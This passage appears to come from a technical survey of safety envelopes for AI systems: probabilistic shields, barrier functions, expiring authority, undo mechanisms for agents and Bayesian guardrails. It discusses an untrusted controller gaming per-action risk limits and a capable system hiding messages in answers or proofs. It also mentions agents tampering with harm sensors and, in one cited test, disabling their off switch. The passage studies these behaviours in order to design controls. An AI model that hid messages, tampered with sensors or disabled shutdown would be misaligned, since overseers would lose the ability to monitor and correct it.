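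At level 4 the safest choice is to open the gate fully, which has a risk of u. Leaving the gate half open at level 3 leads to a flood only if there is a storm today and another tomorrow, so the risk is u². The same is true of closing the gate at level 2. Closing it at level 3 leads to a flood if there is a storm today or tomorrow, so the risk is 2u − u². Leaving it half open at level 4 has the same risk.

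The value of u has to come from evidence. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from a fixed set of past observations and use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to set the width of each interval. After N observations, the true probability lies within

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the estimate, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. Suppose the dam's records contain no storm at all, so that the estimate is 0 and u = η. With 95 per cent confidence and a risk limit of 5 per cent, the shield allows the following.

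| Days on record | u | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.019 | all | all | all | half, full | 11 of 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | all | all | half, full | full | 9 of 12 |
| 100 | 0.136 | all | all | half, full | none | 8 of 12 |
| 20 | 0.304 | all | half, full | full | none | 6 of 12 |

The observed frequency of storms is zero in every row, and only the width of the interval changes. With 20 days of records, the shield is the same as the one from the game, which ignored probabilities. In more complicated settings, a risk limit often keeps an agent some distance from danger. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that limits of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent made an agent on a slippery grid keep a minimum distance from lava tiles.

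A shield that ignores the intervals permits more actions but is unreliable. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared shields built on intervals with shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact. The frequency-based shields often broke the safety limit with small or moderate amounts of data, while the interval-based shields met it. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the main support for interval-based shields is the proof.

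Intervals also can't account for an outcome that nobody has thought of. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that their statistical method cannot rule out an event just because it is absent from the data. The engineers have to know which outcomes are possible, or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. In the dam example, the analyst included storms although the records contained none.

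At level 4, the last two rows of the table allow no action. Under Galesloot and colleagues' strict definition, no shield exists in that case. In practice, they allow the least risky action and any others within a small margin of its risk, so the system keeps running but does not satisfy its limit.

### A limit on each action and a limit on the whole run

Jansen and colleagues call a shield that accepts some risk a probabilistic shield. Theirs compares each action with the safest one available, because a fixed limit might leave the system with nothing to do. The shield allows an action if

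δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. In the dam example with u = 0.043, this allows the half-open gate at level 4, where its risk is 0.084. At level 3, however, opening the gate fully carries no risk, so the shield blocks everything else there, including the half-open gate with its risk of 0.002. The rule is lenient where every action is dangerous and strict where one is perfectly safe.

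Fixed limits and factors share a more serious problem. Both rely on a risk calculated as if the controller will act as safely as possible after the action, and an untrusted controller may not. At the dam with 1,000 days of records, the controller can keep the water at level 3 with the gate half open, day after day, and open the gate fully only when the water reaches level 4. No action in this routine has a risk above 4.3 per cent, but under the worst model the probability of a flood within a year is about 48 per cent.

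With 20 days of records, the worst-case probability of a flood within a year is zero, provided the water starts at level 3 or below. With 5,000 days, it is 99.9 per cent. The extra records lower the upper bound on the storm probability to 0.019, so the shield permits the controller to hold the water at level 4 with the gate half open. This raises B(A), the bound for an untrusted policy, almost to 1.

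Jansen and colleagues themselves warn that a series of bad choices can break the safety requirement with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that factor-based shields guarantee no particular level of safety in Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard models of step-by-step decisions under chance. The paper also proves that no shield of the usual kind can both keep the total risk below a limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave every safe policy unchanged.

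The proof uses five states. The system enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a harmless action and a disastrous one. The limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both ends in disaster every time. When the controller proposes the disastrous action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the second. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, but a shield that allows disastrous actions in both rooms isn't safe.

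Heck and colleagues therefore examine compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible in situations that chance could have produced but didn't, so it can let unsafe policies through. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst, which makes it safe, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield with zero tolerance for added risk. A third kind starts strict and adds choices from the system's logs one at a time, keeping each only if the total risk stays within the limit. It was safe and much more permissive, although the result depends on the order in which the choices arrive.

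Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a shield that keeps a budget, which is the probability of harm that the system may still incur. They solve the problem by making the controller specify, with each action, a budget for each state that could come next. The expected budget under the worst model may not exceed the current budget. In the two-room example, a controller with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, or the reverse, but it can't assign 1 to both.

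They prove that every policy that follows these rules keeps the total risk within the limit under every model in the credal set. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, for every safe policy there is one that follows the rules and earns nearly the same reward. An earlier design, in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also combined a safety guarantee with optimal performance, but it required exact knowledge of the probabilities that matter for safety.

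Suppose the dam with 1,000 days of records has a total budget of 5 per cent. The controller could keep the gate half open at level 3 until the first storm. If the water then returned safely to level 3, the remaining budget would be about 0.7 per cent, enough for four more days with the gate half open. After that, the controller could take only riskless actions. The bound of 5 per cent now covers the whole run, however long it lasts and whatever the controller's objective.

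### Barrier functions

Many machines have states that vary continuously, and the marking procedure doesn't carry over directly. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing the most permissive shield for such systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case. A common alternative is a *control barrier function*, which measures the distance from danger and limits how fast that distance may shrink.

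Let h(x) be positive when state x is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. Suppose the machine moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + w, where u is now the control action and w is a disturbance that can take any value in a set D. The shield allows u only if

min over w in D of ∇h(x) · ( f(x) + g(x)u + w ) ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive constant. In words, even under the worst disturbance, the safety margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. It may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small. A margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, so it never reaches zero.

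For a reservoir that must stay below 10 metres, the margin is 10 minus the water level. If rain can raise the water by at most W metres an hour, the condition says that the gate must lower it by at least

W − α × (10 − level)

metres an hour. Take α = 0.1. If W is 0.5, the gate can stay shut at 2 metres, but it must release 0.1 metres an hour at 6 metres and 0.4 at 9 metres. If the engineers are less sure about the rain and set W at 0.8, the required release at 6 metres rises to 0.4.

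A gate that can release at most 0.5 metres an hour can't meet this stricter condition above 7 metres. Choosing a different function wouldn't help, because rain that adds water faster than the gate can release it will fill the reservoir from any level if it lasts long enough. The engineers would need either evidence about how long such rain can last or a bigger gate.

Even where a barrier function exists, it may block much more than necessary. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses only affine functions (a linear function plus a constant). These are easy to compute, but they fit the true safe region poorly, so they must be overly conservative to be safe.

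### Authority that expires

An envelope can also limit how long a system may act. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, propose approving a system for a fixed period and verifying it again before the next. The main advantage is that the system stops by default. If the people in charge are distracted or a communication line fails, its authority still expires at the end of the period.

A shorter period also lowers the bound. Under the dam's per-action shield with 1,000 days of records, the worst-case probability of a flood is 48 per cent over a year but about 1.1 per cent over a week that starts at level 3. The weekly risks still add up, so the lasting reduction in risk comes from what the staff do at each renewal, such as checking the forecast or lowering the water first. According to Ammann, a shorter period is easier to verify, but the next verification has to be ready sooner.

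Stopping the controller can be as dangerous here as in a moving car, because the dam's gate might be stuck closed. The certificate therefore has to cover what happens after the controller stops, and the delayed effects of its actions. For example, a program allowed to run for an hour can send an email in the last minute that will still be there the next day.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with shields that look only a limited number of steps ahead. In one of their test environments, an agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping. With each look-ahead they tried from 6 to 75 steps, the trained agents came to harm in 40.1 per cent of episodes. When the shield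 looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agents never came to harm.

### Limiting what an answer can convey

For a system that only answers questions, the envelope can limit the amount of information in the answer. A capable system could otherwise hide a message in a correct answer, or choose among correct answers to influence whoever reads them. Ammann proposes requiring two proofs, that the answer is correct and that no other answer would be. The system can then only give that answer or decline, and a choice between two outcomes gives it at most one bit of influence.

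Factorising a number is a suitable task because, if the system must list the prime factors in ascending order, only one list is correct. Writing a program that sorts names is unsuitable because many different programs would work, and the choice between them could carry a message. The choice of proof could carry a message too, since a true statement usually has many valid proofs, so the checker should discard the proof and pass on only the answer. It should do so at a fixed time, because the timing could also carry information.

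The number of bits matters because k bits allow 2^k different outputs, and a worst-case bound has to cover every one. With one bit, people can examine both outcomes before they ask the question. Ten bits give 1,024 outcomes, which a team could still check. A message of 100 characters from a 32-character alphabet carries 500 bits and has more than 10^150 possible versions. Bits also add up across repeated questions, so ten one-bit answers have 1,024 possible combinations.

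Where uniqueness is too strict, Ammann suggests capping the entropy of the system's choice, the usual measure of how unpredictable it is. A worst-case bound needs a cap on the number of possible outputs instead, because ordinary entropy is an average and can be low even when many outputs are possible. Suppose a system gives a standard reply 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of a million alternatives at random. Its entropy is only about 0.03 bits, but it has a million and one possible replies, and any of them might be harmful.

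Even a one-bit answer can matter a great deal if the question is dangerous. If someone asks how to make a poison, the only correct answer is still a recipe for it. The uniqueness proof stops the system from steering users through its choice of answer, but people remain responsible for which questions they ask.

### Safe actions that nobody could prove safe

Restricting a system to an envelope rules out every useful action outside it, including many that would have done no harm. Suppose the true probability of a storm at the dam is 1 per cent. With 20 days of records, the shield blocks six of the twelve actions. Five of them have a true risk of 2 per cent or less, well within the 5 per cent limit, and only the sixth, closing the gate at level 4, should be blocked. The town loses water because the records are short. More evidence would fix this, but for continuous systems the undecidability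 result means that some safe actions may stay blocked however much anyone learns.

When data are very scarce, few actions may remain permitted. Galesloot and colleagues tested their shields on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. With small datasets, the shielded agents almost never learned unsafe behaviour, but they didn't reach the goal either.

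An envelope can also prevent the system from gathering the evidence that would widen it. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent, when the limit is 20 per cent. A cautious shield blocks this unexplored action just as it would block one known to be dangerous. The agent then never tries it, so the interval never narrows, even if the true risk is 10 per cent.

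This caution can even make a system less safe. In a simulated aircraft-avoidance task, their shield had a limit of 5 per cent, but the trained agents came to harm in 8.3 per cent of episodes. The agents had found a mediocre route early on. Because they flew it often, its intervals were narrow and it looked safer than the alternatives, so the shield kept them on it even where a better route may have existed. (The method they used to estimate the intervals comes with no guarantee for limited data, so this result doesn't contradict the proofs for methods that have one.)

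Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5 per cent of its training steps and choose at random from all actions. This produces the missing evidence, but the shield's guarantee doesn't cover those steps.

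## Permitting only actions that can be undone

An agent that explores beyond its shield needs some other protection, and one option is to let it do only what someone can undo. This idea also applies well beyond exploration, since people may be able to correct harm that they cannot predict. Suppose an agent edits the price list of an online shop. An engineer would need a model of the customers, the competitors and every program that reads the list to predict whether an edit will do harm. Showing that the shop can get its old prices back requires only a copy that the agent cannot alter and someone with the authority to restore it.

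*GoEX* (2024), a design for running language-model agents, builds on this idea. Users look at what the model's code did and then keep the result or roll it back, instead of checking the code before it runs. The design also includes ways to confine the damage. A wrong price, for example, is usually easier to notice after the code runs than to predict from the code, but a customer may pay it before anyone notices.

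### What it takes to undo an action

Suppose the system is in state s and takes action a. Let D measure the distance between two states, and let a *return policy* ρ be the procedure that should undo the action. The action is reversible within time T and to tolerance d if there is a return policy ρ for which

min over m in C of P( D(current state, s) ≤ d at some moment before T | m, a, then ρ ) ≥ 1 − r,

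where r is the risk of failure that the designers accept. The left-hand side is the *lower probability* of a successful return, the lowest probability that any model in the credal set assigns to it.

The same return policy has to work under every model. It can react to what the agent observes, but it can't rely on knowledge the agent doesn't have. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example with two possible ways back, each equally likely to be the right one. A way back certainly exists, but if the wrong one is a dead end, an agent that has to guess returns only half the time.

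Returning to an earlier state does not undo the harm that people suffered in between. If a program managing a power grid disconnects a street and reconnects it an hour later, every switch is back in its old position, but someone on a home ventilator may have died. Under the definition, the disconnection is reversible if the state s describes only the switches, but not if s also describes the residents.

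*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring a state that a software agent has changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party that wants it back must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If a customer has already paid a wrong price, the last condition fails. The shop can still refund the customer, which is enough for many purposes, but Waghmare and Sufi class this as compensation rather than restoration.

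### A bound on lasting harm

Suppose an agent takes n actions. Under every model in the credal set, each action is a harmful error with probability at most p. If it is one, the probability that nobody catches and undoes it in time is at most q. The probability that a given action does lasting harm is then at most p × q. Expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent, so

expected number of lasting harms ≤ n × p × q.

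The probability of at least one lasting harm can't exceed the expected number of lasting harms, so a bound on the expected number also bounds the probability. With 200 actions, p = 0.05 and q = 0.001, that bound is 0.01. If actions can't be undone and each may be harmful with probability up to 0.05 whatever has happened before, the bound on the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.95^200, which exceeds 0.9999.

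The agent in this example may still make ten harmful errors on average, and the bound is low only because people correct nearly all of them. If an error does harm that people cannot undo, as with the ventilator, q is 1 for that error.

The factor q has two parts: the probability that nobody notices the error in time, and the probability that the undo fails once somebody has noticed. A perfect backup reduces only the second. If the shop keeps old price lists for 30 days, an error first noticed in the annual accounts cannot be undone.

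To show by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that q is at most 0.001, engineers need people to catch and undo 2,995 independent trial errors without a failure, because 0.999^2995 is just under 0.05. The trials also have to resemble real errors. Undoing thousands of randomly chosen edits is weak evidence about q if the harmful edits are the ones that nobody notices or that also damage the backup. If one fault could both cause the errors and disable the undo, q is 1 and the bound on the expected number rises from 0.01 to 10.

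### Exploring only where there is a way back

Many algorithms for learning by trial and error assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This property, called *ergodicity*, fails if the agent can do something irreversible, such as crash a helicopter. Moldovan and Abbeel require an exploring agent to preserve ergodicity with a chosen probability. Their agent starts from a home state and explores until someone recalls it at a random moment. Its exploration is δ-safe if a single return policy would then bring it home with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

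"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" proves that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case. The paper's algorithm therefore imposes a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces each unknown transition probability with its average and subtracts a correction for uncertainty, which gives a provable lower limit on the probability of return. The agent may miss some safe policies, but it never accepts one whose probability of return, under its beliefs, is below δ.

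Moldovan and Abbeel tested this with a rover in a simulation of a real 2-by-1-kilometre patch of Martian terrain. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and never get out. They used the drop in the entropy of the rover's height map to measure how much each version learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Fall in entropy |
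| --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A moderate requirement of 0.70 improved performance, but tightening it to 0.98 removed most of the gain. The correction for uncertainty was essential, because a rover that used only average probabilities did as badly with a requirement of 0.98 as with none.

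The method certifies only an average probability of return, taken over one set of beliefs. An average of 0.98 is compatible with a 2 per cent belief in a model under which the rover never gets home. If the evidence doesn't rule that model out, it stays in the credal set, and the upper probability of losing the rover is 1. A worst-case certificate would have to meet the return condition under every model in the credal set, so the rover could visit fewer places as the set widened.

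Being able to return is not enough to ensure safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests several exploration methods on terrain at the same Martian coordinates. One avoided unsafe places but ignored the return journey, and soon reached a spot with no safe path onwards. Another checked only that it could return. Under its model every place was reachable, so the check excluded nothing and it explored unsafely. The method that required both safety and a way back covered over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach.

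### Learning what can be undone

Return probabilities can be calculated exactly for small grids. For robots with many joints, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. One performs the task, and the other, the reset policy, tries to return the robot to where it started. The reset policy also learns to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Before the robot takes an action, the system checks this estimate, and if it is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over.

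This resembles the switching rule of the Simplex architecture, but it relies on a learned estimate instead of a proof. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced *hard resets*, in which a person has to put things back, by 78 per cent without lengthening training. A simulated arm that pushes a puck eventually performed as well as with ordinary training and needed half as many hard resets. A simulated robot running near a cliff edge needed a tenth as many hard resets and performed better.

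To allow for errors in the estimate, Eysenbach and colleagues train up to 50 networks and can use the most pessimistic estimate. This resembles taking the minimum over a credal set, except that all the networks learn from the same experience and can share the same mistake. In the grid world, the pessimistic version also stopped exploring when the threshold was high. More fundamentally, the robot learns to avoid a dangerous state only after visiting it or a similar one. The method therefore requires accepting a few failures, such as falls from the cliff, which is reasonable in simulation but much less so when the system controls a power grid.

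Grinsztajn and colleagues, in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), estimate reversibility without making the agent try to return to an earlier state. They train a network to predict which of two events from a past run came first. If a broken cup always comes after a whole one, an irreversible step probably separates them. A theorem shows that return is unlikely when the reversibility estimate is low, but a high estimate does not guarantee that return is likely.

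For example, a robot might start most of its runs in a cellar, reach the hall upstairs in one run out of a hundred, and almost never go back down. In nearly all runs that include both places, the hall comes after the cellar. The network therefore learns that a robot in the cellar tends to reach the hall later, and it rates the step down as easy to undo, even though the true chance of getting back up is 1 per cent.

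*Learning to Undo* (2025) adds two criticisms of such estimates. They look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they can miss a way back that takes more steps, and they apply a single threshold to every situation. Its method keeps a running estimate from experience and adds an explicit rollback. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned estimate more modestly, with a classifier that checks whether an agent is already in an irreversible state. All these estimates are heuristics that can reduce the number of accidents considerably, but none provides an upper limit on q.

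### Penalties for lost options

Some irreversible effects are part of the job, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore allow such effects at a price. The agent maximises

reward − β × d(s; s′),

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and β sets the price.

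The simplest choice for d is 1 if the agent can no longer reach the baseline and 0 if it can. An agent that has broken one vase then pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead counts the options that the agent has closed off:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ),

where |S| is the number of states and R(s; x) is the probability of reaching x from s under the best policy (or a discounted version that counts slow routes for less). Take a world that consists of three vases, each whole or broken, so that there are eight states. From the state with every vase whole, the agent can reach all eight. After breaking one vase it can reach four, and the penalty is 0.5. After breaking all three it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.875.

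This is an improvement, but the penalty for each additional broken vase shrinks quickly. With a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5, and breaking the other 99 adds less than that in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. A related measure, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve each of a set of arbitrary goals.

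The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent with either option-based penalty takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it and make the starting state unreachable. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, it includes a broken vase, so some versions of the agent collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and following the later effects of each, avoided both faults.

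However, doing nothing is a poor baseline for a moving car, just as it is with relative harm bounds. An agent driving on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing.

In a further test, the agent disabled its off switch under some versions of the penalty that counted only lost options, presumably because an agent that is off can't reach anything. It left the switch alone under versions that also counted gained options, although penalising gains can discourage useful changes too.

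None of these penalties guarantees a limit on harm, because a large enough reward outweighs any of them, which is what lets the agent make the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences. Designers can write those preferences down for a grid world, but an engineer who could do so for an open environment would have less need for a general penalty.

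### Undo for software agents

Actions are easiest to undo inside a computer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context and beliefs, which a system can always roll back by truncating the context, from the outside world, which it can only partly restore. Much of the recent engineering concerns undoing changes to the outside world.

*CoAgent* (2026) points out that it is often too late to plan an undo after the action. A deleted database, for example, cannot be reconstructed without a saved copy. Each tool in the paper's system therefore has three parts. The first saves everything the undo will need, such as a copy of the database, the second carries out the action, and the third can restore the earlier state until the agent's session commits its work. The system then deletes the saved material, and the action can no longer be undone.

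Other systems undo several steps together. SagaLLM and STRATUS, both described in *POLAR* (2026), borrow the *transaction* from databases, a group of steps that either all take effect or are all reversed. In SagaLLM, a language model writes a compensating action for each step in advance, and the system runs these actions in reverse order on failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep a group of them or have an undo agent reverse them. In *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a graph records which steps depend on which, so that a failure rolls back only the steps it affects.

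*Cordon* (2026) reports that rolling back files took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials with scripted failures. Stopping bad runs early also cut model calls from 162 to between 119 and 127, and token use by about a quarter. These results do not show that rollback is reliable. Even if all 15 rollbacks left no trace, they would support only q ≤ 0.18 with 95 per cent confidence, and the bound in the example with 200 actions would then be 1.8 expected lasting harms.

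Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's changes to a file that someone else had edited since. Restoring the saved copy recovered the old file exactly but erased the other person's work. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes succeeded when they affected different paragraphs and stopped for a decision when they overlapped. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created could also delete a row that someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so an automatic comparison with that earlier state would have reported success.

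Undoing an action is itself an action, and it can do harm. If an untrusted agent controls the undo command, that command belongs to its action set and the bound has to cover its misuse. The saved copies used to restore earlier states also need to be kept where the agent can't delete them.

Most agents that run for long periods lack even these tools. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and finds that the ability to undo effects outside the system is rarer still. One reason is poor record-keeping. If a system doesn't log which decisions relied on a piece of stored information, nobody can tell what to repair when it turns out to be false.

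### The model behind the undo

Predicting that an action can be undone requires a world model, just as predicting harm does. For a private file the model can be small, but it has to include anything that could prevent the file from being restored. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register listed committing in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, as restorable, but they found that the documented way of undoing a commit did not restore everything if a merge was pending.

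Judgements of reversibility often differ. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools from the register, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 placed the tool in a less reversible class. Much of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might already have seen the change.

Even an action that only reads can have an irreversible effect. To load a web page, an agent sends out an address, which can contain private data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that asked for approval before every write would have done so at that action in 18 of the 29. A second rule used the same events but also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read any data, and it would have asked for approval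 at that action in all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the first rule asked for approval 1,895 times and the second 1,904 times.

### Reversible steps with an irreversible sum

A series of actions may be impossible to undo even if each action could be undone right after it was taken. For example, a rover with enough charge to drive 100 metres can drive 51 metres from base and still undo the last metre, but it can no longer get home. Similarly, if each undo may leave a difference of up to d, then 200 of them may leave a difference of up to 200d.

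Permanent change can also happen when each action must be undoable within a time limit. Suppose a company lets an agent automate one task a week, on condition that staff can take the task back within a month. Every step meets the condition, but after two years the people who knew how to do the work have left, and the company can't return to the old arrangement within a month, or perhaps at all.

A list of reversible actions can't prevent this. Moldovan and Abbeel show that the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, since safety may depend on how often the agent repeats it. They therefore measure whether the agent can return to a fixed home state, a test that would stop the rover at 50 metres. But a fixed reference point led the other agent to take the customer's sushi, and restoring a fixed snapshot erased a colleague's work. A reference point that moves with the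 world avoids those faults but permits slow change. A reasonable compromise is to use a fixed reference point only for the few things that must stay recoverable, such as the charge needed to get home or the staff needed to run the plant, and let everything else change.

### Acts that nobody can take back

An agent that may only write drafts cannot reply to a customer. Sending messages, publishing results and giving patients drugs are useful largely because they affect other people, and those effects are hard to reverse. In Waghmare and Sufi's register, 115 of the 203 tools that do more than read are labelled as in the least reversible class.

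A few such acts can account for most of the bound. If five of the agent's 200 actions are emails, q is 1 for those five. The bound on the expected number of lasting harms is then 195 × 0.05 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.05, or about 0.26 instead of 0.01. Almost all of it comes from the emails, so better backups would barely lower it.

*CoAgent* marks external mail and payments as unrecoverable and delays them until all higher-priority agents have committed their work. This prevents the system from sending a message based on work it later undoes, but it doesn't make the message less likely to be wrong. Bringing the total down to about 0.015 requires reducing the probability of a harmful error in each email from 0.05 to 0.001 before sending.

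Inaction can also have irreversible effects. A patient whose doctor waits for certainty may become too ill to treat, and a rule that forbids only irreversible actions does not account for harm from such delays.

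## Screening each action and asking a human when none passes

Screening checks every action before the system takes it, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The system may propose anything it is able to do, and a separate component, a *guardrail*, rejects any proposal whose estimated probability of harm is above the limit.

The argument for screening each action is that one action in one situation is easier to judge than every action in every situation. An action envelope has to be designed for any situation the system may meet, whereas a guardrail can use what the system has already observed. It can therefore allow an unusual action that no list would have included, or reject an ordinary action when it is dangerous. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio proposes such case-by-case judgements to supplement tests before deployment,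 which he regards as spot checks.

### A committee that answers to the data

A theory here is a world model that also gives a probability of harm for each action. If the bound on harm is the highest probability that any theory gives, a large set of theories will nearly always include one that predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a theory only while the data leave it reasonably plausible. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which is updated by Bayes' rule after each observation.

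The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory belongs to the *cautious set* if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it, where α is between 0 and 1. The guardrail rejects an action if any theory in the cautious set gives a probability of harm above the limit.

Suppose a shop's agent is about to email a customer, the limit is 5 per cent, and there are five theories of what the email will do.

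| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability that the email does harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.1, the cautious set contains theories A, B and C. Their highest risk estimate is 1 per cent, so the agent may send the email. The set excludes D because 0.04 is less than a tenth of 0.99. With α = 0.02, D joins the set and blocks the email, and with α = 0.005 the set contains all five theories. A guardrail that averaged over the theories would put the risk at 2.3 per cent and let the email through.

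Let p* be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the risk that the designers accept of the bound failing. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × p*,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the highest figure in the cautious set, for every action and at every moment of the run.

The proof tracks the probability that the system assigns to the true theory. Misleading data can lower this probability, but its reciprocal never rises on average. If the reciprocal were a share price, buying at the start and selling once it had risen by a factor of 1/δ would not be profitable on average, so the chance that it ever rises that far is at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory's probability stays at or above δ × p*, which is more than α. Since the theories' combined probabilities never exceed 1, the true theory then always qualifies for the cautious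 set, and the highest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

An easier version of the result assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Enough data then identify the true theory, and the guardrail can rely on the one theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. But an agent's actions change what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The general theorem does not need this assumption and holds from the first step.

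The risk δ covers the whole run, however long it lasts, although the harm that the limit allows still adds up with each action.

A small α can also help prevent an agent from tampering with the sensors that record harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record it. The two agree as long as the sensors work, so the data can't separate them. With a small enough α, the cautious set probably contains both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt to do so.

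### Ten arms that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a *bandit*, a simple decision problem in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers, called arms, and receives a random reward. Their bandit has ten arms, and each arm has some of ten possible features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set near the best arm's average reward, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. High rewards are therefore dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

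The agent knows the features but not the list, and each reward tells it a little more. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Over 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared four guardrails:

- the cautious set, with various values of α
- the version for independent data, although the data here are not independent
- the average over all theories
- a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true list

The cautious set rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The version for independent data was about as conservative as the cautious set with a small α. Even the cheating guardrail let the agent explode often when the limit was 10 per cent per action,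 because 25 actions at that limit carry a combined risk of about 93 per cent.

Ten features give 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts with all of them equally probable, so the true list has a prior of 1/1,024. For δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail is overcautious.

Under the experiment's rules, an α this small initially puts all 1,024 lists in the cautious set, including the one on which every feature counts. The explosion threshold is about 4.1. An arm with five features has a 14 per cent chance of exploding when averaged over all the lists, but an 81 per cent chance on the most pessimistic one. If the limit is 10 per cent, only arms with two features or fewer pass. In about 57 per cent of episodes, no arm has so few features, so the episode ends before the first pull.

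Larger values of α let the agent do more, but the theorem no longer covers them. In a separate test without any guardrail, the cautious set usually underestimated the probability of harm when α was large and the true probability was 0.5. Overall, it overestimated harm most of the time, but mainly for less dangerous actions.

When the guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode stops. In a bandit, the only loss is the remaining reward. The experiment relies on the unexamined assumption that stopping is safe, which may be false for a car or an insulin pump.

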